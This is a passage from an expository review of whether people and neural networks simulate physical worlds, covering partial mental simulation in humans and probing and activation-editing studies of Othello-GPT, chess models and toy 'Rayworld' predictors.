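where *p*(*G*|*H*) is the chance of landing on the grass after a hit. The longer question mentions the cannonball, so people always simulate it, and their estimate is *p*(*H*) × *p*(*G*|*H*).

Suppose a sphere starts above the hole and a cannonball has a 0.8 chance of hitting it. The sphere has a 0.7 chance of landing on the grass if it is hit and a 0.05 chance if it isn't. The estimate for a hit and a landing on the grass together is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Full simulation gives 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57 for the grass alone, which is slightly higher, as it should be. If people leave the cannonball out of the simulation, their estimate for the grass is 0.05, because the sphere almost always drops into the hole. If they leave it out 13% of the time, their average for the grass falls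 to about 0.50, so they wrongly rate the grass alone as less likely than both events together. For a sphere that starts above the grass, with a 0.95 chance of landing there if nothing hits it, the same calculation gives 0.78 for the grass, which is above 0.56, so the error doesn't occur.

Bass and colleagues tested this on 60 new people, with 15 scenes that varied the sphere's starting position and the cannonball's path. People also rated the separate probabilities in the formula, so the researchers had to fit only *p*(*S*), for which the best value was 0.87. Across the scenes, the predicted gap between people's ratings of the two events together and of the landing alone correlated with the actual gap at 0.91. People made no error on average over all 15 scenes, rating the two events together 5.9 points less likely than the landing alone. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they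 rated the two together 9.0 points more likely.

The correlation is weaker evidence for partial simulation than it looks, because full simulation also predicts that the gap will vary between scenes. But full simulation can't make the gap positive. The better evidence for partial simulation is that people made the error in scenes where forgetting the cannonball should cause it. They also made it at some starting positions where the model predicts almost none, and Bass and colleagues accept that other processes, such as how much an object stands out, probably play a part. The study tested only cannonball scenes. It's harder to say what people leave out of a still picture of a tower when the added statement is about the weight of one block.

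On this view, people still run a mental simulation, but it doesn't cover the whole scene. The view needs a rule for what counts as relevant, and Bass and colleagues leave that rule for later work. Without it, partial simulation is as hard to refute as the proposal that people use shortcuts like those in video games.

### How much can people simulate at once?

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues had already looked for other signs of incomplete simulation. Their 2019 paper, *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, argues that any simulator has to keep track of every interacting object, advance them all in step and give consistent probabilities. Their longer 2021 article, *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, argues that these requirements clash with what psychologists know about thinking in general.

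In a test of the first requirement, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of fallen blocks, only one of which could have come from that tower. The other three had blocks missing, added or altered. People chose correctly in 6.3 of 14 trials on average, when guessing would give 3.5. Even when each wrong picture lacked three of the ten blocks, they were right only 69% of the time.

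But the tower stayed on the screen, so people could have solved many of the trials by counting blocks or comparing colours. Their poor scores may reflect how carefully they checked the pictures more than how they simulate. The researchers also acknowledge that a mental simulation might track every block without making the details available for other judgments.

In a test of the second requirement, 60 people watched the first two seconds of two separate chains of events, such as marbles rolling down ramps, and judged which would finish first. They were right in 4.8 of 12 scenes on average, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had designed the scenes to mislead, so that at the end of each clip the object that would finish second was moving faster, had got further or had fewer obstacles ahead. A simulator that advances both chains together should still get the order right. Someone who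 follows one chain and then the other has to remember and compare two durations, which is much easier to get wrong.

People may well simulate moving objects one at a time. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, asked people to watch moving objects and then continue the motion in their minds up to a set point. With one object, their estimates were close to the truth. With two, a model that moves one object at a time fitted their responses better than a model that moves both together. The preprint, *The capacity limits of mental simulation*, reports nine preregistered experiments with 313 people. Difficulty in making two responses, noise and low motivation didn't explain the limit. Very strong cues that the two objects belonged together reduced it but didn't remove it.

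A limit of one moving object is hard to reconcile with the theory that people simulate ten falling blocks. People may treat a tower as a single group, although the experiment with grouping cues suggests that this would help only partly. Alternatively, the limit may apply to deliberate imagining, while judgments about towers come from a faster process that people can't observe in themselves. That would make the limit compatible with the tower model, but it would also mean that we can't learn much about the simulation engine from experiments on imagination.

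### Closed boxes and cut pendulums

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus object to simulation more broadly. They set out their argument in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) and extended it with two members of Ludwin-Peery's group in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021). In the later paper, they call simulation theories too weak because people answer many questions that simulation can't answer, or can answer only very slowly. They also call the theories too strong because the theories predict that people will do well on problems where people do badly.

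A person can tell that objects shaken in a closed box are still inside by using the rule that things in a closed container stay there. Applying this rule takes the same effort for any number of objects. A simple simulator has to check each pair of objects for collisions at every time step, which means 45 pairs for 10 objects and 190 for 20.

Sometimes there isn't enough information to start a simulation. Suppose a locked suitcase with a shirt in it goes missing on the way to Chicago and turns up in Dallas, still locked. Anyone can tell that the shirt is inside without knowing what happened to the suitcase. In principle, a simulator could sample thousands of possible journeys and find the shirt inside at the end of each, but it's hard to believe that people do this.

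Defenders of simulation mostly accept this point, and one of their own experiments supports it. Kevin Smith and colleagues had people watch a ball bounce around a table and continually guess which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation model matched most guesses. But when the obstacles forced the ball to reach one target first whatever path it took, people knew the answer much earlier than the model predicted.

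The argument that simulation is too strong an account of human physical judgment rests on people's large, systematic mistakes. When asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, many people draw one that isn't even roughly right, which perceptual noise can't easily explain. Yet people do well on the same problem when they have to place a bucket to catch the weight.

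So people may have a usable simulation but fail to use it. In another example, people had to judge which of two glasses, one wide and one narrow, must tilt further before it pours when both are filled with water to the same height. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better. Bass and colleagues likewise suggest that many of the classic errors come from still pictures and verbal descriptions, which may not prompt people to simulate.

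Davis and colleagues reply that a theory has to specify in advance which problems people will simulate, or it makes no general predictions. They also warn that a simulation can be the result of reasoning rather than its source. In one experiment, people read that a carpenter turned a screw because the boards were too tightly connected, and then found it easier to turn their own hand anticlockwise. But they must already have worked out that the carpenter was loosening the screw, so any mental picture of the turn came after that inference.

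### Rules first, simulation when needed

In *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) tried to predict when people simulate. They used balance beams, which psychologists had long cited as evidence that people reason with rules. If a beam has three blocks two units to the left of the pivot and two blocks four units to the right, weight times distance is 6 on the left and 8 on the right, so the beam tips right. Someone who compares only the weights will wrongly answer "left".

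In one model of how people judge whether a beam will balance, they try methods that take little effort before those that take more. They first check whether the beam is symmetrical and, if it is, answer that it will balance. Otherwise, some people compare the weights and, if one side is noticeably heavier, answer that it will fall. People run a noisy simulation only if these checks haven't settled the question. In the best fit, people went straight from symmetry to simulation in 56% of cases, compared weights in between in 36% and guessed in 8%.

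Across three experiments with 98 people, the accuracy of the mixture of simulation and rules on each beam correlated with theirs at 0.89. Simulation alone did worst of all the versions tested. The mixture fitted 85 of the 98 people better than simulation alone and 73 better than rules alone, although for many individuals the difference was too small to be reliable. It also predicted new people's accuracy on more complicated beams without refitting, with a correlation of 0.79.

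Rules alone also do not easily explain why people become more accurate as the difference in weight times distance grows. A rule based only on which side is heavier gives the same answer whether the difference is small or large, while a noisy simulation makes fewer errors when the difference is large.

The researchers argue that the mixture efficiently balances the chance of a right answer against mental effort. They couldn't measure effort, so they assumed that symmetry checks took the least and simulation the most. They found that the observed mixture was close to the best one across a range of moderate values for effort. This makes efficiency plausible, but the researchers had a lot of freedom in choosing their assumptions. A later experiment tested the idea more directly by changing how often the weight rule worked on practice beams, and people adjusted their mixture of methods to suit.

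Ma, Li and Zhu (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, propose a different order, in which people start with simulation and switch to a heuristic when simulation becomes too demanding. They tested this by asking 43 people how far a cup of marbles would have to tilt before the marbles poured out, in 54 set-ups. Each order may be right for different problems, because people can see a beam's symmetry at a glance but have no equally quick check for a cup of marbles.

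### Searching for a part-time simulator

If a network works in a similar way, standard tests could easily miss its simulator. Suppose a network answers questions about the cannonball scenes and sometimes ignores the cannonball, as people do in Bass and colleagues' account. A probe for the cannonball's predicted position would work when the question mentions the cannonball and sometimes fail when it doesn't. A researcher who pooled all the questions would find the probe slightly inaccurate and might blame noise. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would show the difference.

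Interventions have the same problem. If a network answers 60% of balance-beam problems with a rule and simulates the other 40%, even a perfect edit to the simulated state can change at most 40% of the answers. A researcher might conclude that the state matters little, even though it determines every answer the rule doesn't. If the network simulates two objects one at a time, a probe for both positions at the same moment will fail, although each position may be decodable at its own time.

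Human results suggest possibilities to check in a given network, but they can't show which of them hold. Many networks process all parts of a scene in parallel, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to share people's limit of simulating one moving object at a time. Training usually rewards correct answers however the network reaches them, so it can favor shortcuts.

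## Reading the state: probes on models trained on game moves

Board games are convenient for testing whether a network represents the state of its environment, because the list of moves determines the board exactly. If a probe predicts that a square holds a black piece, a short program can replay the moves and check the prediction.

The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. An occupied square stays occupied, but its disc can change colour many times.

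Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network used for language models. Each of its eight layers produces 512 activations per move. It was trained only to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far, with an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 playable squares. It was never given a board, the rules, or the fact that C4 is next to B4.

After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

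### Training and scoring a probe

To test whether the network represents the board, the researchers recorded the 512 activations at one layer after a move in a game, and labelled each square of the true board black, white or empty. For each square, they fitted a probe that turns the activations into a probability for each label. They scored the probes on the 20% of examples they had held out.

The linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the list of activations, *W* holds 512 weights for each of the three labels, and softmax converts the three weighted sums into probabilities. The nonlinear probe is a small network with a hidden layer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

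| Accuracy at the best layer | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Nonlinear probe | 74.6% | 90.6% | 98.3% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a form that a weighted sum can read.

They then edited the board. They kept the nonlinear probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read one square differently:

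*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired board and *α* sets the size of the step. Editing a single layer had little lasting effect, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and partly undo the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

If the edited board has ten legal moves, the network's ten top predictions should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move among the top predictions, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. Across 1,000 edits, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is particularly good evidence that the network uses the board, because its training games could not have contained those positions.

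### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion that the network represents the board nonlinearly about a year after it was published, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same network but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy.

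A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. Suppose a network represents *m* and *t*, and a linear probe tries to compute a score *am* + *bt* + *c* that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

- A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1. The scores are *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive.
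- A disc is white when *m* and *t* differ. The scores are *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, which also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative.

No weights can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can combine *m* and *t* itself.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the desired label to the activations in each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

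These results came from a network trained on random games, and the same methods worked poorly on the one trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games, and trained a network on the text of 16 million human chess games. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's representation of the board to erase a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal with that piece missing from about 41% to as much as 92%, although it also blurred the representation of some other pieces.

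The chess network also represents the players' skill, which isn't visible on the board. A linear probe on its activations distinguished strong players from weak ones 90.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for a probe on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a direction for high skill to the network's activations raised its win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%.

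The Othello result also holds in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which needs no labelled boards.

### When a probe score is misleading

A probe's high score can be misleading if the probe computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. The nonlinear probe for black and white discs probably did part of the computation, by combining whether each disc belonged to the current player with which color that player had. But it can't have computed the whole board from the moves, because the same kind of probe scored only 74.6% on an untrained network.

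Sometimes the input already contains the information a probe is trained to recover. In Othello, a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if its symbol appears in the list of moves, so a probe can identify every empty square without information about flips. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer, as soon as the network had copied information between moves.

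A probe on an untrained network may do nearly as well as one on a trained network, because randomly mixing the moves still preserves some information about them. The comparison also depends on how well the researcher fits the probe. Li and colleagues report about 73% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, while Nanda and colleagues report about 35%. Always giving the most common label would score about 46%, so the 35% probe was probably poorly fitted, which makes the trained network look better than it should.

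Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that someone can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, without the network. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, Garg's floor uses whether each square has been played, by which player and how long ago. It amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg retrained the probes on the original network:

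| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 92% |

For the last row, the rounded figures give (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.93, and the unrounded ones give 0.92.

The linear probe for black and white is almost 75% accurate, which is worse than a method that ignores flips, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network computes flips at all. The original linear score of 79.6% doesn't beat that method either. But the probe for "mine" and "theirs" gets right most of what the method gets wrong by ignoring flips.

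The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original study used. Against the same baseline, that study's 98.3% accuracy would close about nine-tenths of the gap to perfect accuracy.

The floor also depends on which simple inputs a researcher allows. With only the move number and the square's position, the floor is 0.62. A floor that included a rough rule for guessing flips would be higher than 0.80, and every probe would recover less of the headroom. The choice of inputs therefore has to match the question, which here is whether the network computes flips.

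Comparing a probe's accuracy with a baseline can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network in which a linear probe could read the board, but edits showed that the network didn't use this information to choose moves. In a four-layer network, edits worked about as well as in the original eight-layer one.

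### How the network works out the board

An Othello simulator would start with the four central discs and apply the moves one at a time, which can take up to 60 steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't perform 60 sequential steps for each prediction. It also can't keep updating the previous board throughout a game, because it would run out of layers. If layer 6 finishes computing the board after move 20, the network can use that board only from layer 7 onwards when it processes move 21.

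In a 2024 research post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues proposed that the network works out the board using a collection of heuristics. They found a neuron, one of the network's individual computing units, that applies a rule to only one part of the board. If the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the colours.

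In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from a short series of questions such as "Is E2 theirs?" In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

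To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For moves outside the central squares, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move.

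A model that uses local rules may still be running an algorithm. A reader commenting on the post by Lin and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If the checks all happened at once, an observer might mistake them for unrelated rules. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all of them. The A4 neuron is evidence against such a description, which would apply the same rule everywhere on the board.

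There is some evidence that the directions the network uses to store the board share structure. A standard linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) instead gave each square a vector **r** and each label a vector **f**. Their probe turns the activations into a matrix **B** and scores a label for a square as **r**ᵀ**Bf**. It reached nearly perfect accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the standard probe, and edits based on it worked almost perfectly.

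Much of that saving would occur even if the squares had nothing in common. Three probabilities that add up to 1 need only two numbers, which reduces 192 directions to 128. The new probe used the equivalent of 104, so the further saving from shared structure is modest. The square vectors are more interesting. They form a curved surface on which the rows and columns keep their order, so the network has learned some of the board's geometry from arbitrary symbols.

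The network also represents what each move changes. Nanda and colleagues could read which discs had just flipped, and when they removed this information, the network's predictions changed largely as expected. Singh and colleagues mention separate work that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. These circuits don't follow the kind of rules that decision trees can describe, so Lin and colleagues' rules are probably only part of the network's method.

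### Two games in one network

A network that learns two versions of Othello has to determine which rules apply. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, whereas standard Othello flips them all. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games and lead to different boards.

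The network learned a largely shared board representation for the two games. Probe directions learned from one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions. The representations differed mainly on squares whose states were likely to differ between the games.

Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of rules to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. Part of it responds strongly to squares that differ between the games and hardly at all to the rest. They then altered the circuit on lists of moves that were legal in both games. Without this change, standard Othello moves received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one game. Pushing the circuit towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

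This separates state from rules more cleanly than any of the original experiments did, because the researchers could change which rules the network followed while barely affecting how well it represented the board. But they tested only one network size, with equal numbers of games from each version.

The network handled a more distant variant, DelFlank, differently. In this variant, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Long lists of moves that are legal in both DelFlank and standard Othello almost never occur in random DelFlank games. When the researchers constructed such lists, a probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate, but a probe for the DelFlank board was 67% accurate. The DelFlank probe worked well on ordinary DelFlank games, but on these lists the network had settled on standard Othello early. A probe that scores well on typical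 games can fail on unusual ones because the network has stopped tracking the state the probe was trained to read.

Another pair of games had the same rules but different symbols for the squares. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated at first, but after a rotation to align them, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. The board representation therefore doesn't depend much on which symbols the moves use.

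### Detecting illegal moves

If the network has learned the rules, its activations might show when a move breaks them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of violation from each other.

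These probes need labelled examples of illegal moves. The researchers also built a detector that needs only legal games for comparison. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,

where *z*ₜ is the list of activations at move *t*. The detector compares each distance with the usual one at that stage of a legal game, and flags a move if the distances become unusually short from that point on.

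Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector scores the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rises to about 75% with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into simpler features. The detector does better on moves that trap nothing (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%). It is too weak to use as an alarm. It also uses several later moves to score the current one, so it can't stop a violation as it happens.

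### A board, heuristics or both?

Late in the game, Othello-GPT seems to reach an answer by shortcuts and also use its internal board, perhaps to refine that answer. If it always worked out the board before choosing a move, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct set of legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the reverse order. Simpler rules may be enough by then, because fewer squares are empty and each empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the network's internal board at this stage still changed its predictions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

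Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models commonly combine sophisticated mechanisms with simple heuristics. "A bag of heuristics" reasonably describes much of how Othello-GPT computes the board, but these heuristics write to a common board representation that later layers read. Editing that representation makes the model predict moves that are legal on the edited board, even when legal play could never produce that board.

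This conclusion applies best to networks trained on very large numbers of games. The board state was only partly readable from the network trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that this network can accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same position.

Probes can decode the board from the activations of Othello-GPT, the strongest case among these networks, and editing that encoded board changes its next-move predictions to match. These results don't establish that the network is a simulator. It receives every actual move as input, and the experiments score only its next prediction, so they don't test whether it can start from an edited board and keep that board correct over a series of further moves.

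## Editing the state: when a change to the model acts like a change to the world

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its predicted moves to match, but that result comes from one game. Brodjian and colleagues asked which worlds allow such edits. They trained the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, on a series of small worlds, changing only the world between runs. Each network learned to predict the next observation from the previous ones.

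They measured whether a network is editable, meaning that setting its latent state to match a chosen state of the world makes it predict the next observation in that world.

### Altered Othello and moving discs

One group of worlds consists of standard Othello and three simpler versions:

- With adjacent placement, a player may put a piece next to any of their own pieces. Trapped pieces still flip, but only 0.27 flip per move on average, compared with 2.2 in the standard game.
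- With adjacent placement and no flips, a piece keeps its colour for the whole game.
- With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a piece's square determines its colour.

An edit changes the colour of one piece after 20 moves. The network should then predict the moves that are legal on the changed board.

In the other group, called Rayworld, two discs glide across a flat area at constant velocity. An observer sends out a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns 0.8 if it hits the bright disc first, 0.4 if it hits the dim one first, and 0 if it hits neither, so a frame is a row of 128 numbers. The frame doesn't give depth directly, but a more distant disc covers fewer rays. An edit moves one disc to a random free spot and leaves both velocities unchanged. Some versions have larger discs and only 16, 8 or 5 rays.

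### Three ways to edit

Let *z* be the activations at one point in the network, *s*\* the desired state of the world and *z*\* the edited activations.

The simplest editor inverts a linear probe *f*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*:

*z*\* = *z* + *αW*⁺(*s*\* − *f*(*z*)).

The formula takes the difference between the desired state and the probe's current reading, and makes the smallest change to the activations that removes it. The matrix *W*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *W*, converts the difference into a change in activations, and *α* scales that change. At *α* = 1, the probe reads exactly *s*\*. In the earlier example with three activations, the formula adds 1.5 to *a* and 1.5 to *b*.

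Gradient steering, the method used in the original Othello-GPT edits, adjusts the activations in small steps guided by a nonlinear probe. Here it takes 100 steps and repeats the edit at later points in the network.

The inverse map works in the opposite direction from a probe:

*z*\* = *g*(*s*\*).

Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network, *g*, on about 1.2 million pairs of world states and activations. It predicts the activations from the state, and the editor overwrites the existing activations with this prediction. The training pairs come from ordinary runs, so *g* never learns from examples of successful edits.

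### Scoring an edit

An edit can fail by changing too little or by spoiling the rest of the prediction, so Brodjian and colleagues use two scores. Take a world with five rays, in which an edit moves the bright disc from the second ray to the fourth:

| Next frame | Ray 1 | Ray 2 | Ray 3 | Ray 4 | Ray 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World without the edit | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| World with the edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
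| Network's prediction after the edit | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The Edit Index looks only at the rays that should change, here the second and fourth. The prediction's typical error on them (the root of the mean squared error) is 0.2 when measured against the edited world and 0.6 against the unedited one. The index is

(0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = +0.5.

It runs from −1, when the prediction matches the unedited world, to +1, when it matches the edited one.

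Edit Fidelity covers the whole frame. It compares the prediction's error against the edited world with the error that the network would make if nobody had edited it:

1 − (error with the edit) / (error without the edit).

If the unedited network predicts the first row of the table perfectly, Edit Fidelity is 1 − 0.126/0.506 = 0.75. If the edit also erases the dim disc on the fifth ray, the Edit Index stays at +0.5, but Edit Fidelity drops to 0.57. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if its average Edit Index is at least +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25.

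### Good decoding, failed edits

The decoding score below is the fraction by which a linear probe reduces the error of a simple guess. The guess is always the average for disc positions and velocities, and the most common content of each square for Othello.

| World | Decoding score | Probe inversion | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
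| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Discs, 128 rays | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Discs, 8 rays | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Discs, 5 rays | 0.85 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

The last three columns give the Edit Index. The decoding scores are all high, but the edits range from nearly complete success to nearly complete failure, and the world with perfect decoding has the worst edits.

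Some of the high probe scores don't depend much on training. With standard placement and no flips, a probe on an untrained network also scores 1.00, because the list of moves shows which squares are full and each square determines its colour. In the 128-ray world, a nonlinear probe scores 0.97 on the trained network and 0.95 on an untrained one. Training made the discs' state easier for a linear probe to read, raising its score from 0.74 to 0.87, but most of the information was already in the frames.

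Impossible boards alone don't explain the failures in Othello. More than half of the edits to standard Othello produced boards that no legal game can reach, and these edits worked about as well as the others.

In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, the edits failed at least partly because of the editor. A single inverse map for every step of the game failed, but one trained only on step 20 reached +0.86 at that step. It also worked at nearby even steps but failed at odd ones, when the other player moves. The network can evidently respond to a changed colour, but the activations that produce this response depend on whose turn it is.

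Adjacent placement doesn't always prevent probe edits from working either. Chawla and colleagues edited a network that had learned both standard Othello and DelFlank, the variant with adjacent placement in which trapped pieces disappear, and probe directions worked in both games. They edited every layer and scored the edits differently, so the numbers aren't comparable. But in DelFlank, as in standard Othello, later moves change or remove pieces already on the board, so a predictor has to do more than record where each player moved.

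### What the inverse map writes

Brodjian and colleagues think the inverse map succeeds with the discs because the network holds a partly drawn picture of the next frame, rather than the discs' positions in a form that the probes missed.

They tested this by passing the activations after each layer straight to the output layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared after the third layer, and most of the frame had appeared after the fifth. The inverse map's Edit Index rose over the same layers, from +0.06 after the first to +0.44 after the third and +0.57 after the fifth. The map apparently works by writing this partly formed frame into the activations.

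The inverse map doesn't just recall similar training examples, since averaging the activations from the ten most similar ones gave an index of only +0.33. But a small network trained to draw the next frame directly from the discs' state, without the transformer, scored +0.61 on the same edits, about as well as the inverse map. A powerful inverse map can do much of the drawing itself, just as a powerful probe can compute a variable that the network it reads didn't. The inverse map's success therefore shows that people can control the transformer's next prediction using positions, but not that the transformer represents positions.

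In standard Othello, by contrast, the inverse map succeeds only after the fourth and fifth layers, and probe inversion stops working after that. When Brodjian and colleagues prevented the last two layers from reading earlier moves, predictions hardly got worse, but they got much worse when the restriction began at the fifth layer. The network seems to work out the board state by the middle layers and then calculate the legal moves from it.

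This explains an odd result from 2023. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a linear probe recovered the board with 99.5% accuracy from the last layers of a similar network, but edits to the last two layers had no effect on its moves. By those layers, the network has probably already used the board, and the probe is recovering a copy that no longer affects the move.

### The least a predictor has to keep

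Why would a network trained on discs not represent where the discs are? Brodjian and colleagues base their answer on the causal state, an idea from a branch of physics and information theory called computational mechanics. In the definition given by Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next:

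*h* ~ *h*′ if and only if *P*(future | *h*) = *P*(future | *h*′).

Coin tosses have only one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, and the last symbol shows which one it is in. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does, and that no equally predictive summary takes fewer bits on average to store.

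The state of the simulator that produced the observations is enough to predict them, but it may contain more than a predictor needs. In the game where the pieces always form the same checkerboard, the simulator stores the colour of every piece. A predictor needs only which squares are full and whose turn it is, because each square determines the colour of its piece. Editing one piece's colour therefore targets a variable that the network did not need to represent separately.

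Training on prediction rewards a network only for keeping the distinctions in the causal state. It would not reward a larger network any more for representing the simulator's own state. The networks in this study already close at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the history and the best possible prediction.

In standard Othello, the board conveniently summarizes a complicated history, and Brodjian and colleagues suspect that few simpler summaries would predict as well. In the moving-disc task, by contrast, the discs travel in straight lines and are usually visible, so a network can predict the next frame by shifting the lit patches in the last few frames, without working out where the discs are in two dimensions.

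The causal state explains which distinctions a network can drop, but not how it stores the rest. In two further versions of the disc world, the frames show the discs' positions much more precisely, either through smooth shading or through five observers. A predictor then has to keep much more information about position, and linear probes on the trained networks scored at least 0.96. But edits with these probes still failed, with indices between −0.19 and +0.02. The networks may have stored the positions as pictures.

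Results from changing the probe's target support this. Brodjian and colleagues replaced the discs' coordinates with categories based on each disc's apparent width and position in the frame. In the 5-ray world, this raised probe inversion from +0.14 to +0.51 and gradient steering from −0.10 to +0.60. In the 8-ray world, dividing the area into a grid, without reference to the frame, also helped, but less than the frame-based categories did, so part of the gain comes from using categories instead of coordinates.

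### Preparing for an unknown viewpoint

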